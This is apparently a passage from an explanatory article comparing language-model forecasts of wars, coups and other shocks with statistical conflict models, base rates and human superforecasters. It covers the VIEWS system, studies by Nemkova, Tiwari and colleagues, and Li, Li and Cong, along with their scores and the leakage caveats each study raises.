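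The researchers say they do not intend the questions as a conventional benchmark. Their study shows that models can produce relevant analysis of a crisis from a large, confusing collection of news. To test whether a model can foresee such a war, they would have needed to ask about Iran and many other countries months earlier, before the buildup began.

### The statistical forecasts a model must beat

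Political scientists already make forecasts for many countries at once. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, a system that forecasts conflict deaths each month, up to three years ahead. It uses data on past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions.

PRIO (2025) listed the ten countries or territories where VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in 2026. Ukraine came first, with 28,300, and Burkina Faso tenth, with 1,200. Iran was not on the list. Pakistan was fourth, and in February major fighting broke out between Pakistan and Afghanistan, according to CrisisWatch. The list gives only central estimates, so it does not show the probability VIEWS assigned to a large war in Iran.

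VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. But wars often last for years, and PRIO does not say how many countries a forecaster would have identified by repeating the previous year's list.

Older figures show how much VIEWS depends on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reproduces results from 2019 for small areas on a map, scored with two measures. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen area with conflict received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen area without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average precision is the share of areas with high forecasts that really had conflict, averaged across different cutoffs for a high forecast.

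| VIEWS model | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Basic model plus conflict history | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Combination of all models | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Most of the improvement came from conflict history, which helps least where there has been no recent violence. The table also shows that a system can rank areas well and still raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 areas have a conflict, and a system flags 80 of those 100 along with 5 percent of the other 9,900. Of its 575 alarms, 495 would be false.

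Forecasts of a single expected death toll can also hide a small chance of disaster. Hegre, Vesco, Colaresi and their colleagues (2025) therefore asked research teams for whole probability distributions in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*. Thirteen institutions submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, before the outcomes existed. As of February 2025, the organizers' own benchmark model led both the country and the local rankings, according to PRIO. Since specialists had not yet beaten that benchmark, beating a coin flip is not a demanding test for a language model.

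### Language models against a simple conflict model

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B with a simple statistical model at predicting escalations of armed conflict in 22 countries. Conflict counted as escalating if deaths over 30 days exceeded 130 percent of their recent level. The test covered the latest 30 months for each country up to February 2026, and conflict escalated in 132 of the 660 country-months.

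The language models received only the country's name and the dates. The statistical model, a logistic regression, received no country name but had eleven measures of the previous 30 days, including deaths, the number of events and whether violence was rising. Each forecast was a yes or no. Nemkova scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of yes forecasts that were correct with the share of escalations that were predicted.

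| Forecaster | F1 | F1 with recent event counts added |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 |
| Always answers yes | 0.333 | – |

Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from seven countries that receive little English-language coverage for their level of violence, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which receive the most, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were labeling countries as violent or peaceful instead of forecasting change. This would be a serious weakness in forecasting shocks, because a model that labels a country peaceful would miss a war that starts there.

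The logistic regression caught all five of those escalations but also raised about 17 false alarms. Escalations occurred in only about 4 percent of the cases, so catching them all may be worth the false alarms for a government that can respond using few resources.

The comparison favors the regression in one respect, because it used data from the previous month. In a second test, Nemkova gave the language models three months of event counts, and their overall scores got worse. Those counts left out the number of deaths, on which the answer depended. Leakage is a smaller concern because most of the test months come after the two models' stated training cutoffs, and GPT-4o missed even the heavily reported escalation of October 2023. The larger limits are that both models are old and that yes-or-no answers cannot show whether a model distinguishes a 2 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

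*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on conflicts in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East from 2020 to 2024, with and without access to recent news and data. Llama 2's training data covers part of that period, so its results for those years could partly reflect recall of the events.

### When a weaker forecast still helps

A language model can be less accurate than a statistical system and still improve it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 resolved questions from markets, forecasting crowds and databases. If *g* is the existing forecast and *f* is the language model's, the combined forecast is

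*g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

The weight λ determines how far to move toward the language model. With *y* as the outcome, the weight that gives the best average Brier score is

λ = − average of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*) / average of (*f* − *g*)²

The weight is positive when the model tends to disagree with the existing forecast in the direction of the truth.

Suppose 20 of 100 countries each have an 8 percent risk of a coup and the other 80 each have a 0.5 percent risk. A statistical system forecasts 2 percent for every country, while a language model forecasts 30 percent for the 20 dangerous countries and 2 percent for the rest. The language model's excess Brier score is 0.0099, eleven times the statistical system's 0.0009. But the language model picks out the right countries, even though it badly exaggerates their risk, so averaging the two forecasts still helps. The best weight on the language model,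 0.21, brings the forecast for the dangerous countries to 8 percent and removes four fifths of the statistical system's excess score.

A tester needs outcomes to estimate that weight. The 20 dangerous countries would average between one and two coups a year. An estimate from a single year would be −0.07 if there were no coups and 0.46 if there were three.

Tiwari and colleagues used resolved questions to estimate weights for several language models. They estimated separate weights for each source and pulled them toward a common set when a source had few questions. The best single model had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for the existing forecasts after calibration. Combining them lowered the score to 0.073, an improvement of 3.35 percent (95 percent interval, 1.80 to 4.90 percent).

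| Source | Questions | Existing forecast | Combined forecast | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED (conflict) | 72 | 0.155 | 0.149 | −0.0006 to 0.0124 |
| FRED (economic data) | 214 | 0.168 | 0.160 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |
| Yahoo Finance (share prices) | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | −0.0002 to 0.0009 |
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |

The existing forecast for the three databases was an average of standard statistical models. The language models clearly improved the forecasts for economic data, probably improved them for conflict, and made almost no difference for share prices.

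The results provide little evidence about rare shocks because Tiwari and colleagues do not report low-probability questions separately. The conflict questions can't have been mostly about rare events, because if fewer than about 19 percent had resolved yes, always forecasting the base rate would have scored better than the statistical models' 0.155. The economic result also does not show that the models can foresee a recession or a default.

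The average weight on the language models fell from 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the lowest participation to 0.03 in those with the highest. A market on a coup in a small country would probably have few traders, so a language model might add more there than in a busy market. The models also added about twice as much when they were not given the existing forecast, which is a reason to collect their estimates before showing it to them.

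Leakage is possible because the researchers generated the forecasts after the events, but it is limited. The two gpt-oss and two Llama models had no web search, and every forecast date was at least 31 days after the model's stated cutoff. The researchers acknowledge that this cannot rule out contamination. A separate final test used 1,173 questions from February 26, 2026 onward. The gain was 0.0023, with an interval that included zero. They estimate that confirming the 0.0025 gain from the main set of questions would take about 1,800 separate events, but the final test had only 947.

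### Polymarket questions and the base rate

In their Polymarket study, which also compared successive Claude models, Li, Li and Cong tested whether language models beat the simplest statistical forecast, the base rate, on 3,000 resolved questions. The base-rate forecast gave every question in a period the share of that period's questions that resolved yes. The models saw only the question, with no news or market price.

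| Model | Brier score, questions resolved from June 30, 2025 | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The four Claude models' error was 11 to 15 percent lower than the base rate's, but the larger Qwen model's error could not be distinguished from the base rate's.

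Some of these questions resolved before a model's training cutoff, according to Li, Li and Cong's own list, although they treat all the questions as later than training. The cutoff is July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. About two fifths of the questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered in this group had resolved before its cutoff. The leak probably does not explain the main result, because Opus 4.1, the only Claude model with an earlier cutoff, scored best.

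The Claude models may have remembered some prominent events. They did slightly better on heavily traded questions than on lightly traded ones when the questions dated from before the end of 2024, but worse when they dated from mid-2025 onward. This fits the hypothesis that models remember widely reported events best.

The base-rate forecast's Brier score of 0.216 implies that about 32 percent of the questions resolved yes, so the typical event was far from rare. The researchers do not report results by probability. On the 34 later questions about geopolitics, the scores vary widely. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, worse than the small Qwen model's 0.149. Rankings based on so few questions are unstable, so these scores are weak evidence of which model understands geopolitics best.

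### How people did on questions about global risks

Human forecasters have trouble beating simple rules too. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

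Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. One reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule is the most accurate on such questions until a shock occurs, but it can never predict one. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

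One unlikely outcome did occur when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Under the log score, superforecasters received a penalty of 5.4 bits and experts 3.5, a clear advantage for the experts. But the two groups scored nearly the same across all 38 questions, so this one result is weak evidence that experts judge unlikely events better.

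The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy on these questions correlated with their views about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-term results did not help identify whose estimates of long-term risks to trust. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.
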